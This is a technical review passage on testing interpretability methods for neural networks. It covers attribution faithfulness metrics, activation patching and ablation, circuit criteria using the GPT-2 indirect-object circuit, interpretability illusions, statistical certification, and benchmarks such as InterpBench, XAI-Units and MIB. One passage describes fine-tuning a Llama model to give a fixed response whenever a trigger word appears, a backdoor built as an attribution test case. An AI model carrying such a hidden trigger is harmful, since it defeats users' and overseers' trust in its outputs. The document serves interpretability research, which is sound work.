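Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had win rates below 50%, which the paper describes as worse than random. Nine of them were between 45% and 50%, and only two were below 40%. The paper's confidence intervals for other combinations extend up to about five points either way, so many of the 18 may be no different from random, though that would still be a poor result for an explanation. Some individual cases are clear failures. For four short positive reviews, gradients on Llama-3.1 highlighted uninformative words such as "a" rather than the adjectives, and the win rate was 0% under both operators.

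The paper also compared win rates with how closely the highlighted words matched the words people had marked as reasons. For three models on the sentence-pair task, every correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value. Each correlation used between 351 and 493 examples, enough to rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one. This directly supports Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, though only for one task.

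### Changing the metric

Deletion and insertion are two of many ways to score faithfulness. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a benchmark that applies 17 attribution and attention methods to images, 3D scans and point clouds (sets of points that describe a 3D shape). Eleven of its 20 metrics are meant to measure faithfulness. The table gives some of the image rankings, where 1 is best and 17 is worst. ROAD and sufficiency are both faithfulness metrics, and ROAD fills in removed pixels by interpolation.

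| Method | Deletion | Insertion | ROAD | Sufficiency | Average over 11 metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 3 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 5 | 12 | 13 | 7.5 |
| LRP Attention | 6 | 4 | 1 | 17 | 7.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 12 | 11 | 4 | 12 | 8.0 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 10 | 9 | 14.7 |

Deletion ranks integrated gradients above Grad-CAM, while ROAD reverses the order. LRP Attention, a method for transformers, came first on three metrics and last on another. For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether the faithfulness metrics agreed more closely than random rankings would. On average, the metrics passed this test in only 44% of the combinations of image dataset and network. With 11 metrics, the test could miss moderate agreement, but metrics that measured the same property should pass it much more often.

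Relying on one metric is even riskier if a method was designed to do well on it. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method directly on deletion and insertion, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the areas under both curves. The second paper evaluates its results with two operators because the scores are sensitive to the choice of operator. A high score on the optimised metric mostly shows that the optimisation worked, so evidence of faithfulness has to come from operators and metrics that were not used in the optimisation.

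### Which conclusions hold up

No attribution method is best in general. In LATEC's image tests, DeepLIFT SHAP, which compares the network's activations with those for reference inputs, ranked in the top six on nine of the 11 faithfulness metrics. LIME, which fits a simpler model, never ranked above ninth. These rankings mostly carried over to other image datasets and networks, but not to other kinds of data. On point clouds, LIME had the best average faithfulness rank.

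The finding that common gradient methods do worse than random has not been reproduced in tests without retraining. Integrated gradients ranked first on deletion in LATEC, and Klein and colleagues found that VarGrad and SmoothGrad did not substantially improve faithfulness. The comparison between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients also depends on the metric. In experiments by Hsieh and colleagues, Grad-CAM had the larger gap between the two removal orders under all three operators, but integrated gradients did better when they replaced removed parts with zeros and counted only the drop from removing the most relevant parts first.

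Narrower claims are more robust. Gradients for Llama-3.1 on the sentence-pair task beat 97.2% of random token sets with deletion and 90.1% with replacement text, which is good evidence that they identify tokens that matter to that model on that task. An auditor could run the same kind of check on one refused loan by ranking the five fields on the form and replacing them in that order, first with average values and then with values from other applicants. If a ranking that puts rent first beats 115 of the 119 other orders with averages but only 60 with other applicants' values, the auditor can't yet tell the applicant that rent was the main reason for the refusal.

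## Intervening on internal components to test a mechanism

Changing the rent on an application shows whether the loan model's score depends on rent, but not which units carry that dependence. Researchers have to change the activations to test a claim about how the network works internally.

A good description of a component is a poor substitute for intervening on it. In *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes from the AI company Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features that were both active when a language model answered the question "What is the color of grass?" Both seemed to be about green, judging by the texts that activated them and the words they promoted. Suppressing the first changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the second had no effect. But when the question asked for green's hex code, the number that stands for the colour on a web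 page, suppressing the second feature made the model give the code for blue.

The researchers collected 10 groups of such lookalikes, each with one feature that affected the answer, and asked another language model to rank the candidates from their descriptions. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, the usual descriptions scored 0.446. Adding information about which later features each candidate influenced improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, but the descriptions were clearly a weak guide to what the features did.

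### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in the property under study. Suppose the auditor suspects that 12 of the 40 units in one layer of the loan model carry information about the applicant's district. The clean input is an application that scores 3.0. The corrupted input is the same application with an employer from a poorer district, and it scores −1.0. The auditor then does the following:

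1. Run the clean application and save the activations of the 12 units.
2. Run the corrupted application, but overwrite those 12 activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the rest of the network compute as usual and record the patched score.

If the patched score is 2.2, the recovered fraction is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.2 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.80

Patching the 12 units restores 80% of the difference between the two scores. When the auditor patches random sets of 12 units from the same layer, the average score is 0.4, or 35% of the difference restored. Any 12 of the 40 units will carry some of the difference, so the evidence for the auditor's choice is the gap between 80% and 35%.

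Ablation also replaces a unit's activation, but the new value is meant to remove information. The simplest choice is zero, but zero may be an unusual value for the unit. If a unit's activation is always close to 5, the next layer may depend on that 5 as a constant, in which case setting it to zero does damage unrelated to the district. Mean ablation uses the unit's average over many inputs, which removes the variation between inputs but keeps the constant part. Resample ablation uses the unit's value from another input, so it is a form of patching.

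### Four tests for a circuit

Barez and colleagues recommend four tests for a claim that a set of components is responsible for a behaviour. For the loan model, the behaviour is the average 4.0-point gap between applications that differ only in the employer's district.

In the necessity test, the auditor replaces the 12 units with their averages. If the gap falls from 4.0 to 1.0, necessity is 1 − 1.0/4.0 = 0.75. In the sufficiency test, the auditor keeps the 12 units and replaces the other 28. If a gap of 2.8 remains, sufficiency is 2.8/4.0 = 0.70.

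The interchange test swaps the components' activations between inputs and checks whether the outputs change accordingly, as in the patching example. Ablation can make a unit look responsible for the gap when it merely keeps the later layers working, because removing it would also shrink the gap. The interchange test would expose this error, because swapping that unit's activations between two applicants would not make one applicant's score resemble the other's.

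Finally, the specificity test checks whether the components also affect other behaviours. Ablating the 12 units changed the district gap by 3.0 points. If the ablation also changes the effect of repayment history by 0.6 and the effect of income by 0.4, specificity is 3.0 / (3.0 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.75. This figure depends on which other behaviours the auditor includes, so a short list of unrelated behaviours will inflate it.

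| Test | The 12 suspected units | 12 random units (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Sufficiency | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Interchange | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Specificity | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The comparison with random units is as useful for the interchange and specificity tests as for the first two. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. Scores like the auditor's would therefore be respectable, but other components would still account for much of the behaviour.

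### Causal abstraction

The four tests show that certain units matter. They don't show that the units do what the auditor thinks they do. For that, the auditor needs an explicit account of the computation, such as this one with two variables:

- *A* is 1 if the applicant can afford the loan and 0 otherwise.
- *D* is 1 if the applicant seems to come from a poorer district and 0 otherwise.
- The bank lends if *A* = 1 and *D* = 0.

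This account is a causal abstraction of the network if it predicts what the network does both on ordinary inputs and when somebody changes its internal state. To test this, the auditor has to supply an alignment that translates activations into values of *A* and *D*, and changes to *A* or *D* into changes to the activations. Changing *D* in the account then has to give the same result as making the corresponding change inside the network and translating the result back.

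Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such changes for which the network's decision matches the account's prediction. For example, suppose the network approves an applicant with *A* = 1 and *D* = 0. The auditor copies the part of the activations that supposedly holds *D* from the run of a donor with *D* = 1 into the applicant's run. If the account is right, the network should now refuse the applicant. If the decision matches the prediction in 45 of 50 such changes, the accuracy is 90%.

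*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) points out that even 100% accuracy shows only that the account is faithful for the interventions the researchers performed. The score also depends on the mix of swaps. If the account predicts a changed decision in only 10 of the 50 swaps, patching units that have no effect on the decision will score 80%. The auditor should report the accuracy on the swaps where the account predicts a change, alongside the accuracy for random directions in the same layer.

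Causal scrubbing, a stricter related method, replaces activations with those from other inputs that should be equivalent under the account, and checks that the behaviour stays the same. If only *D* matters at some point in the network, activations from any other applicant with the same *D* should work there. The most thorough version of the test treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so researchers often can't run it in full.

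### The indirect-object circuit

The best-studied case is a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention components called heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the other name. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

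They traced the computation backwards from the output by patching one head's influence on another at a time, and arrived at 26 heads with a fairly simple division of labour:

1. Some heads are active at the second "John" and detect that the name has appeared before.
2. The S-inhibition heads move this information to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that later heads pay to "John".
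3. The name mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its score.

To isolate the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all the other heads with their averages over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. These averages preserve the grammar but not the information about which name occurs twice. They then checked the circuit against three criteria.

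Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the whole model's. The circuit's average logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses. If a model has two identical mechanisms running in parallel, either of which is enough, a circuit containing only one of them would be perfectly faithful but incomplete. Researchers test for completeness by removing the same set of heads *K* from both the circuit *C* and the whole model *M*, then comparing the performance *F* of what is left. The difference |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small for every *K*.

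GPT-2 small has backup heads of this kind. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. The new circuit passed when they chose *K* at random or removed one type of head at a time, but it failed badly when they searched step by step for the worst *K*, with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original performance. Most of these sets mixed several types of head, and the researchers could not say what the sets had in common.

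Minimality means that every head in the circuit is needed. The test was to find, for each head, a situation in which removing it made a difference, and in every case the effect was at least 1% of the original logit difference. This is a low threshold, and some heads barely exceeded it.

Faithfulness was the least informative of the three criteria. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit differed by 0.46. Only the completeness tests showed what the simpler circuit was missing.

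The circuit also led to a prediction about new inputs. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle made the model predict John over Mary 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a similar sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that somebody could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. They also studied only attention heads, so the circuit describes how heads pass names around but leaves out the other components in the later layers, without which the model can't do the task at all.

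Researchers still use the task as a test case, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). It has also become the standard task for looking for flaws in the tests.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

The 87% comes from one particular way of removing the other heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven studies that evaluated components or circuits by intervention and found that no two used the same procedure. When they varied the procedure for the indirect-object circuit, its score ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

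Several choices affected the score:

- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Ablating the other heads at every word gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions that the circuit leaves out.
- Ablating individual connections between components gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. In the version closest to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described, the median was well over 100%, so the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.

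The circuit's score also depends on whether one averages the logit differences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.6. Averaging first gives 3.6/4.1, or 88%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 75% and 600%, which average to 338%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues calculated the percentages sentence by sentence, the scores were substantially higher, with a few sentences in the tens of thousands of percent. This spread is a problem with either method, because it means the circuit matches the model on average but is far off on many individual sentences.

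A test of a claim about connections should ablate connections. Other choices about ablation depend on what the researcher wants to explain. When a model must choose between names to complete a sentence, zero-ablating everything outside a circuit also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit that still performs the task must include the mechanism for deciding that. Mean ablation keeps that information and tests only how the model chooses between the names.

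Miller and colleagues show that the choice of ablation matters even when the network's mechanism is known. They used tiny transformers that were compiled from written programs rather than trained. One of them computes the proportion of characters so far that are x's. A connection in it carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero (zero ablation) breaks the program, but replacing its value with the one from another input (resample ablation) changes nothing, so the connection belongs to the correct circuit only under zero ablation. An earlier study had penalized three automatic circuit-finding methods for missing connections like this one. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same ablation as the methods, all three found it perfectly.

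An auditor has to choose an ablation, but can report the result under two or three reasonable ones. If the 12 suspected units score 0.70 for sufficiency with averages and 0.65 with values from other applicants, the choice hardly matters. If the second score is 0.20, the auditor has to work out what the averages were preserving.

### Dormant pathways

Patching whole heads or units is often too coarse, since a variable such as *D* may lie along a direction that runs across many units. Distributed alignment search adjusts a candidate direction step by step until swapping activations along it changes the output as the account predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*) showed that such a swap can produce the predicted change through a route in the network that is normally inactive.

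Their simplest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden units. The units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3. Unit 1 holds *x* but has no effect on the output because its weight is 0. Unit 2 is always 0, though changing it would change the output. Only unit 3 carries *x* to the output.

We now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The two runs differ along this direction only because of unit 1, but the patch spreads the difference over both units and turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the patch doesn't change unit 3, which normally determines the output.

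Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction that encodes whether the indirect object comes first or second in the sentence. They searched in layer 8's MLP, the part of the layer that transforms the activations at each position, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. In the table, 100% means the patch removed the model's preference for the correct name, and anything higher means it reversed the preference on average.

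| What they patched | Average shift in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that the output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that later components ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP moved the output almost halfway to the other name, while patching the entire MLP, which includes that direction, moved it slightly the wrong way. Deleting the part of the direction that has no influence on the output also removed most of the effect, just as it would for unit 1 in the small network. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect after the same deletion.

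Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They make two main objections. First, they argue that the deletion check can reject a correct direction. In the three-unit network, patching unit 3 alone is clearly correct and gives an output of 5. Deleting the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output reduces the result to 1.8, so unit 3 would also count as an illusion by this check. Second, they regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since their own work routinely gives far higher figures, such as about 85% for a reasoning task in a larger model. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the softer measure, arguing that several components may send the same signal, and that three components that each shift the preference by half would together flip the answer.

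The objection about the deletion check is correct for the three-unit network, so a researcher shouldn't discard a direction because of that check alone. But the objection doesn't explain the result for the whole MLP. If the MLP normally carried the information, replacing all of its activations should have moved the output towards the other name. The remaining possibility is that the MLP holds two copies of the signal that always cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their results suggest that such a direction exists in every MLP that sits between two communicating components. Before concluding that a model uses a direction, it is worth patching the whole component that contains it and checking that the patched activations stay within their normal range.

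### Accounts that contradict each other and still pass

The three-unit network raises a wider problem, because two accounts of where it stores *x* name entirely different units and yet both get an interchange accuracy of 100%. In the first account, unit 3 stores *x*. In the second, units 1 and 2 store it jointly. Replacing units 1 and 2 with their averages doesn't change the output, whereas replacing unit 3 with its average ruins it. This favors the first account, but only if the units are treated as the natural parts of the network. Makelov and colleagues note that if the same hidden layer is described with rotated axes, the second account's direction takes the place of unit 3 and the first account looks like the illusion. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula *x* − *x* + *x*, which copies *x* in two equally good ways.

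A trained network has more parts to combine, so it may well have more circuits that pass. For example, the two versions of the indirect-object circuit were both faithful, but only one included the backup heads. An auditor who finds one circuit for refusals should therefore look for others by repeating the search with different random seeds and by excluding units already found. It is much safer to report a unit that appears in every passing circuit than to report any one circuit as a whole. If two passing circuits share no parts, the auditor can report that either is enough, and can remove both together to test whether the network relies on the pair.

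Interchange accuracy has a further weakness: if the alignment may be any function, it can perform the computation that the account attributes to the network. Suppose the auditor's account predicts the network's ordinary decisions correctly. The auditor can then pair up applicants who can afford the loan, one with *D* = 0 and one with *D* = 1, and define an alignment in which "change *D*" means "replace all of this applicant's activations with the partner's". Applicants who can't afford the loan can be paired in the same way, and both partners get a refusal. Every swap then gives the predicted decision, so the accuracy is 100%. It would also be 100% for an account in which *D* stands for something else that fits the same decisions, such as whether the employer is on a blacklist. Because the alignment swaps whole applicants, the result contains no information about how the network represents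 districts.

Restricting the alignment to a single direction rules out this trick, because one direction can't hold an arbitrary list of pairs. But if the network doesn't store the variable along a direction, the search will miss a real mechanism. Researchers who allow curved or many-dimensional alignments need to show that the fit isn't automatic. They can test the alignment on applicants not used to fit it, fit the same kind of alignment to a deliberately wrong account, and repeat the procedure on null models. If a network with random weights also reaches 95%, the score reflects the alignment's flexibility.

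### Uncertainty in the score

Even with a sound test, 50 swaps is a small sample. If 45 succeed, the Wilson interval, a standard calculation for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.79 to 0.96 for the true accuracy. If the auditor had decided in advance to accept an account only at 0.85 or above, this result wouldn't be enough evidence, because the interval extends below 0.85 even though the observed accuracy is 0.90.

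The interval is also valid only if the auditor fixed the number of swaps beforehand. People often run 50, look at the result and run more if it disappoints them, which leads them to claim success too often. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a procedure that remains valid under repeated checking. The auditor first states which inputs the claim covers, how the interventions are chosen and how each one is scored between 0 and 1. The auditor then estimates the average score over all such inputs and interventions with a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals that have at least a 95% probability of all containing the true average, so the auditor may stop at any point.

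The simplest version has a half-width of √(ln(2/*δₙ*) / 2*n*) after *n* interventions, where *δₙ* = 6 × 0.05 / (*π*²*n*²). This spreads the allowed error of 5% over every point at which the researcher might stop. After 50 swaps the half-width is about 0.35, so an observed average of 0.90 gives a lower bound of only 0.55. A more efficient version uses an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value of the true average. The procedure rules out a value once the gambler has multiplied the starting money by 20, because the chance of ever doing that when betting against the true value is at most 5%. These intervals shrink quickly when the scores vary little. In Asiaee's experiments they typically reduced the number of interventions needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

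The procedure also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that look likely to fail. If they choose a type of swap twice as often as the stated distribution would, they give each such result half the weight, so the average still estimates the score under that distribution. In a comparison of five runs per method, this didn't reduce the number of samples needed. Ordinary random sampling needed a median of 88 samples to show that a poor account scored below 0.70, while a method that learned from earlier failures needed 118. Showing that a good account scored at least 0.90 took medians of 1,217 and 3,800 samples, respectively.

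Scoring each result between 0 and 1 means clipping the recovered fraction, so that values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. This prevents a few extreme results from dominating the average, and it stops overshoots from cancelling failures. A circuit that recovers 200% on half the sentences and 0% on the rest averages 100% without clipping and 50% with it. But clipping also gives a perfect score to a circuit that recovers 150% on every sentence.

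The interval covers only sampling error, so the choice of interventions can still change the result substantially. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version, which kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer, agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each kept unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when that chance was 50%. Both figures are precise, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference.

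Asiaee also applied the method to circuits of between three and 13 heads on the indirect-object task. Each circuit recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the clean behaviour, with half-widths of about 0.005 after 2,000 samples. The smallest contained only the three name mover heads, and 840 samples were enough to certify that it recovers at least 95%. Restoring these heads therefore brings back nearly all of the behaviour, yet Wang and colleagues found that removing them reduced the logit difference by only 5%. An auditor who ran only one of these tests would misjudge how much the model depends on these heads.

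## Scoring methods on known answers and against simpler ones

When two tests of a circuit disagree, as they did over the name mover heads, an auditor can't look up the correct circuit, because nobody designed one. Researchers have instead tried building networks whose workings they know and checking whether a method finds those workings. They have also tried applying a method to a useful task and checking whether it does better than a simpler one.

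### Compiling a program into a network

The tiny transformers that Miller and colleagues used came from a compiler that turns a readable program into transformer weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues introduced the compiler in *Tracr* (2023). Its programs use a small language with two kinds of operation. One changes the value at each position separately, as a transformer's MLPs do, and the other averages values from selected positions, as its attention heads do.

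The program that computes the proportion of x's so far has two main steps. It first marks each character with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't, and then averages the marks up to each position. For the input "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler works roughly as follows:

1. It lists every value that each variable in the program can take.
2. It builds an MLP for the marking step and an attention head for the averaging step.
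3. It places them in layers so that the marks are ready before the averaging starts.
4. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream and writes out the weights.

The finished network holds 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the proportion. Only the first MLP and the second attention layer perform any computation, so a circuit-finding method should pick those two and reject the first attention layer and the second MLP.

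Lindner and colleagues also tried to make these networks more realistic by training them to do the same computation in fewer dimensions. The x-counting network still worked with six numbers per position. A compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but the cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean an exact match in direction. The original used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single quantity, so the program no longer described exactly how the network worked. Every benchmark of this kind involves a trade-off between realism and certainty, because the more freedom training has to shape a network, the less sure researchers can be about what it computes.

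### Training a network to contain a circuit

Most of the weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, which is very unlike a trained one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained transformers to follow a given circuit. They assigned each part of the circuit to a component of the network and trained for three things at once:

- The network gives the right output on ordinary inputs.
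- When an assigned component receives its activations from another input, the output changes as the circuit predicts.
- When any other component receives activations from another input, the output stays the same.

The third requirement was new. Without it, components outside the circuit did part of the computation, so the answer key was wrong even though the network met the first two requirements.

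The collection has 86 networks: 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified indirect-object circuit. To score a method, the researchers use it to rate the importance of every connection. They then calculate the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true connection has a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true connections are rated 0.9 and 0.4, and three false ones are rated 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The true connection has the higher rating in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

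Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components (*p* ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison that relied partly on circuits found by hand had not shown which of the two was better. ACDC did not differ significantly from EAP-IG, a much faster method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients at several points between two inputs. The plain version, EAP, uses a single gradient estimate and did poorly.

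### Unit tests for attributions

Attribution methods can also be scored against known answers. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) wrote small networks by hand, each with one known behaviour, and paired them with artificial data. The loan model's unit that computes 0.6 × income − 0.9 × debts + 0.4 × rent would make a suitable test case. If the inputs are 1.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the correct attributions, found by setting each input to zero in turn, are 0.72, −0.45 and 0.36. A method that gives 0.72, −0.45 and 0.06 has a mean squared error of 0.30²/3 = 0.03.

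Other items test harder cases. In one, some inputs cancel the effect of others. In another, a categorical input changes the weight on a numerical one, as when salary matters more for younger borrowers. In a third, a value of zero is informative for some inputs, such as heart rate. The table gives the average errors for the hand-written networks. These errors can be compared within a column but not between columns.

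| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling inputs | Interacting inputs | Informative zeros | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
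| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

Shapley value sampling, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs, performed best on cancellation but worse than the gradient methods on interactions. KernelSHAP and LIME, which fit a linear model to the network's behaviour, performed poorly where that behaviour was far from linear.

The tests also exposed a bug in Captum, a popular software library. On a network where some inputs have no effect on the predicted class, DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9, while a perfect method would score zero. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the error to zero. A poor deletion score would not have shown whether the method, the removal operator or the code was at fault.

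However, the answer key depends on the reference value, which is usually zero. If the auditor compared the applicant with someone whose income was 1.0, the correct attribution to income would be 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 instead of 0.72. Picard and colleagues found the same dependence on the removal operator in deletion tests.

### Do the results carry over to trained networks?

The usual objection to these benchmarks is that a hand-made network may not resemble a trained one. A method could do well on a simple network that does one task and fail on a language model that does thousands. Lindner and colleagues accept this and recommend treating a pass as a minimum requirement. Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case analysis and argue that methods that can't find the right circuit in these small networks won't give faithful results on the most advanced models.

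Hand-made networks aren't easier than trained ones in every relevant way, so that reply fails. In the test with cancelling inputs, the errors of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT fell from 0.175 on the hand-written network to about 0.06 on networks trained on the same data. The hand-written network cancels an input by driving gradients to zero, so a gradient method misses both inputs. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, so some gradient remains.

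InterpBench may have a similar quirk. Its networks had very small gradients, possibly because the researchers trained them until they passed every intervention test. The small gradients could explain why EAP and subnetwork probing did badly. When a method fails on a hand-made network, it is therefore worth looking for the cause, because the failure counts against the method in general only if trained networks share that cause.

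Some direct evidence suggests that InterpBench networks are realistic. Their weights are distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks. Gupta and colleagues also removed the components that ACDC rejected and measured accuracy at different thresholds. In 11 randomly selected cases, the results for ordinary trained networks correlated more closely with those for InterpBench networks than with those for compiled ones. This makes InterpBench a better stand-in than Tracr, but all these networks are tiny and perform one task each. The known circuits are also correct only for some interventions, since components outside them had an effect when the researchers set them to zero.

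The answer key can quickly become unreliable when the test uses a real language model. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. One version responded more reliably but lost more of its other abilities. On that version, deleting parts of the prompt one at a time scored 1.000, meaning that all the attribution fell on the trigger, while integrated gradients scored 0.040. On the less altered version, the scores were 0.078 and −0.006. The five methods kept the same ranking, but the second set of scores is hard to interpret because the trigger determined that model's response less completely, so the correct attribution was less certain.

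### A leaderboard for circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, took most of their test cases from ordinary language models, ranging from GPT-2 small to an eight-billion-parameter Llama. Nobody knows the correct circuits in these models, so the benchmark measures how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's preference for the right answer. Each item pairs an input with a fixed second input, which usually has a different right answer. Everything outside the circuit takes its activations from the second input. The score for one circuit is

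faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

A method has to supply circuits that contain from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. Suppose circuits with 10%, 20% and 50% of the connections have a faithfulness of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1. The empty circuit scores 0 and the full model 1 by definition. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between this curve and a perfect score of 1:

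0.1 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.15

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, here 0.93. A lower circuit-model distance (CMD) means the circuits behave more like the model. A higher CPR means the circuits contain more of the components that help the model answer correctly. CPR can exceed 1 if the isolated circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

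This table includes methods from the original benchmark and from a competition that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). The first column gives results on an InterpBench network with a known indirect-object circuit. The others give the CMD on trained models.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 |
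|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Average of four methods | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Filtering unstable connections | – | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

EAP-IG on inputs was the best overall method in the original benchmark. In the competition, one team improved on EAP-IG's CMD for several tasks by resampling the training data and discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples, but this approach did far worse than EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions with Llama. Another team averaged the ratings from four methods and raised the CPR for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task from 1.85 to 2.43. This gain shows that averaging is good at finding helpful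 components, but the full model scores 1, so circuits that score this far above it are poor descriptions of the model.

The CMD also gives little weight to the circuits a person might have time to study, those with up to 5% of the connections, because they occupy only a twentieth of the curve. A method whose small circuits recovered nothing would lose about 0.05. The difference between 0.03 and 0.02 could therefore reflect a real improvement in small circuits or almost nothing, so a researcher who wants a readable circuit should compare the faithfulness scores at that size directly.

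The methods rank differently on the known circuit than on the CMD tests, which is a concern. EAP with average activations beat EAP-IG on the known circuit but lost badly to it on GPT-2. Part of the reason may be that the CMD tests use activations from a second input, which favours methods that use the same intervention to find the circuit. Patching each connection individually should measure each effect exactly, yet it did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that the effects of removing single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together. With only one known circuit, we can't tell which ranking is right, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat a low CMD as proof that a circuit is correct.

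### Finding where a model stores a variable

In MIB's other track, researchers start with a hypothesis about how a model does a task and look for the activations that hold one of the variables in that hypothesis. For example, they might hypothesize that a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, and look for the activations that hold the carry. Since 30 + 47 has no carry, copying those activations from that sum into 17 + 25 should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The score, called interchange accuracy, is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

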